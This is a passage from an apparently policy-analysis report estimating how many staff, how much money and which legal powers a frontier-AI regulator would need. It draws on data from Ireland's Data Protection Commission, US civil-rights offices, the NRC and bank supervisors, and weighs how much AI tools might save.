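Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 295 staff and a budget of €29.12 million at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). About a quarter of the staff handle complaints, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). They concluded 2,569 formal complaints in 2025, or about 35 per person, almost the same as OCR's 36 investigations per person.

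The match is probably a coincidence, because the two offices count different things. The DPC closes many complaints by explaining the law or reminding a company of its duties, which OCR would count as technical assistance. The DPC's staff also handled thousands of simpler inquiries. Still, the DPC's figures support the assumption that a caseworker completes dozens of ordinary cases a year, not hundreds.

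The DPC's large cases are much slower. It has three teams for large-scale inquiries and finished four inquiries in 2025, including one that ended in a €530 million fine for TikTok. It doesn't publish the hours they took, but if three teams finish four cases a year, the 3,000 hours assumed for a formal case against an AI developer may be too low.

The DPC's experience also shows that hiring may not keep pace with demand. Its staff grew by 18 percent in 2025, and it closed 11,734 cases of all kinds, 12 percent more than in 2024. But new cases rose by 45 percent, to 16,160. By the backlog rule, 4,426 more cases were waiting at the end of the year than at the start.

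### Expertise and pay

An office can have enough positions but too few people in them to do the work. HHS says OCR has many vacant investigator positions. Seven of the NRC's resident inspector offices fell below 90 percent of their planned staffing in 2025, although the NRC says this was an improvement on earlier years.

Vacancies can have serious results. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, could not fully staff a team for Signature Bank because its New York office was short of examiners, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*. When the bank failed in 2023, the FDIC had been considering stronger action but would not have taken it until the following quarter.

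Few people can judge whether a frontier model's safety tests were adequate, and most of them could work for an AI company. The DPC's pay budget averages about €71,000 per employee. AI companies pay experienced engineers several times that, and leading researchers far more. A regulator doesn't have to match these salaries for everyone, since most of its staff would be investigators, lawyers and managers. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. A national regulator with a budget of $181 million could afford that, but it would take a quarter of OCR's appropriation. Government pay scales may also forbid salaries that high.

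A regulator could train people instead. The NRC is expanding its apprenticeship program to take a new class every year. The DPC has recruited technologists and is building a technology laboratory. But training takes time, and AI companies could then hire the people a regulator trains.

Supervisors who work closely with one company may also come to share its views, especially if they hope to work there. The Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office therefore rotate comparable staff every five years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Rotation takes extra hours because each new supervisor has to learn the company's systems. It would take even more in AI, where so few people have the knowledge to take over.

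### Stable money and the power to demand evidence

Fees from the supervised companies can protect a regulator from the flat budgets that weakened OCR. The NRC expects fees to cover about 85 percent of its main budget in fiscal 2027. Frontier developers could easily pay for their own supervision. The middle estimate of $23 million a year comes to about $1.5 million per developer, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every 12 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

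A government can still choose to have fewer supervisors when fees pay for them. The NRC's request for 1,276 reactor posts is 15 percent below the number in its 2025 budget. Bank regulators also cover their own costs, and they are shrinking too. American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* reports that the FDIC's division for complex institutions lost more than 20 percent of its staff in 2025. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision division in Washington from about 500 people to 350 by the end of 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that the cuts would make supervisors slower to respond to risks.

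Offices that depend on yearly appropriations can lose even more. The Department of Education's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes spending 42 percent less than in 2025 on salaries and benefits at its own Office for Civil Rights, which also relies on complaints.

Legal powers affect staffing because cases take longer when a company withholds evidence. In 2025 the DPC visited 13 organizations that had ignored a complaint or a request for data. Some owners cooperated once staff explained the law, and some businesses had closed. A visit like that can save months of letters. A large AI developer is unlikely to ignore a regulator, but it can send thousands of pages that don't answer the question, or go to court. The DPC reports that companies brought more lawsuits over its inquiries in 2025. A regulator with direct access to a developer's test records would need fewer investigators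 than one that had to request each document, but more people who could understand the records.

### How much work could AI tools save?

AI tools could reduce the hours some tasks take, but they also make it easier for people to file complaints. Most of the evidence on these tools concerns choosing which organizations to inspect. Karanicolas gives several examples in a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses one tool to flag suspicious company filings and another to look for insider trading. The Environmental Protection Agency and the University of Chicago tested a tool that chose which hazardous waste sites to inspect, which improved detection of violations by 47 percent.

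With that improvement, an agency could find the same number of violations with about a third fewer inspections, but each inspection would take just as long. The tool was also built from an agency's many past inspections, and a new AI regulator would have none. Random audits in its first years would provide the data for such a tool and an estimate of how many organizations break the law.

Karanicolas warns agencies not to assume that technology will always improve their work. Agencies rely on most people obeying the law voluntarily, and mistakes by an automated system could damage the trust that makes people willing to comply. If that happened, the regulator would have more violations to deal with.

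More recent evidence shows regulators using AI for their own paperwork. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it to help find overlaps and steps they could combine when they reviewed inspection procedures. The agency is also spending more on AI for licensing, oversight and writing rules. But its staff justified the 38 percent cut in inspection hours mainly by the industry's better safety record, so the cut is weak evidence of how much work AI can replace.

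Ireland's experience suggests the opposite. Many of the complaints behind the 45 percent rise in 2025 came from people who had used AI, which the DPC says made the documents longer and more complex. Some pasted in a chatbot's entire answer along with the question they had asked it. The DPC was on course for more than 20,000 new cases in 2026.

If AI tools cut the time to screen a complaint by 80 percent and the time for investigations, audits and large statistical cases by 30 percent, the national regulator in the model would need 704 posts instead of 1,008. If complaints also rose by 45 percent, it would need 913, which would erase about two thirds of the saving. The time savings are assumptions, because regulators don't seem to have published measurements of the hours AI saves them per case.

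Current AI systems can probably do more than these examples suggest, most of which involve older or simpler tools. A capable system could read a developer's test logs, compare them with its published promises and draft questions for an investigator. It would save less staff time in cases that lead to a fine, because a person has to take responsibility for the decision and defend it on appeal. A frontier supervisor would need to avoid using a developer's model to examine that developer's records. It could use a competitor's model or run an open one on its own computers, but it would need technical staff to check the results.
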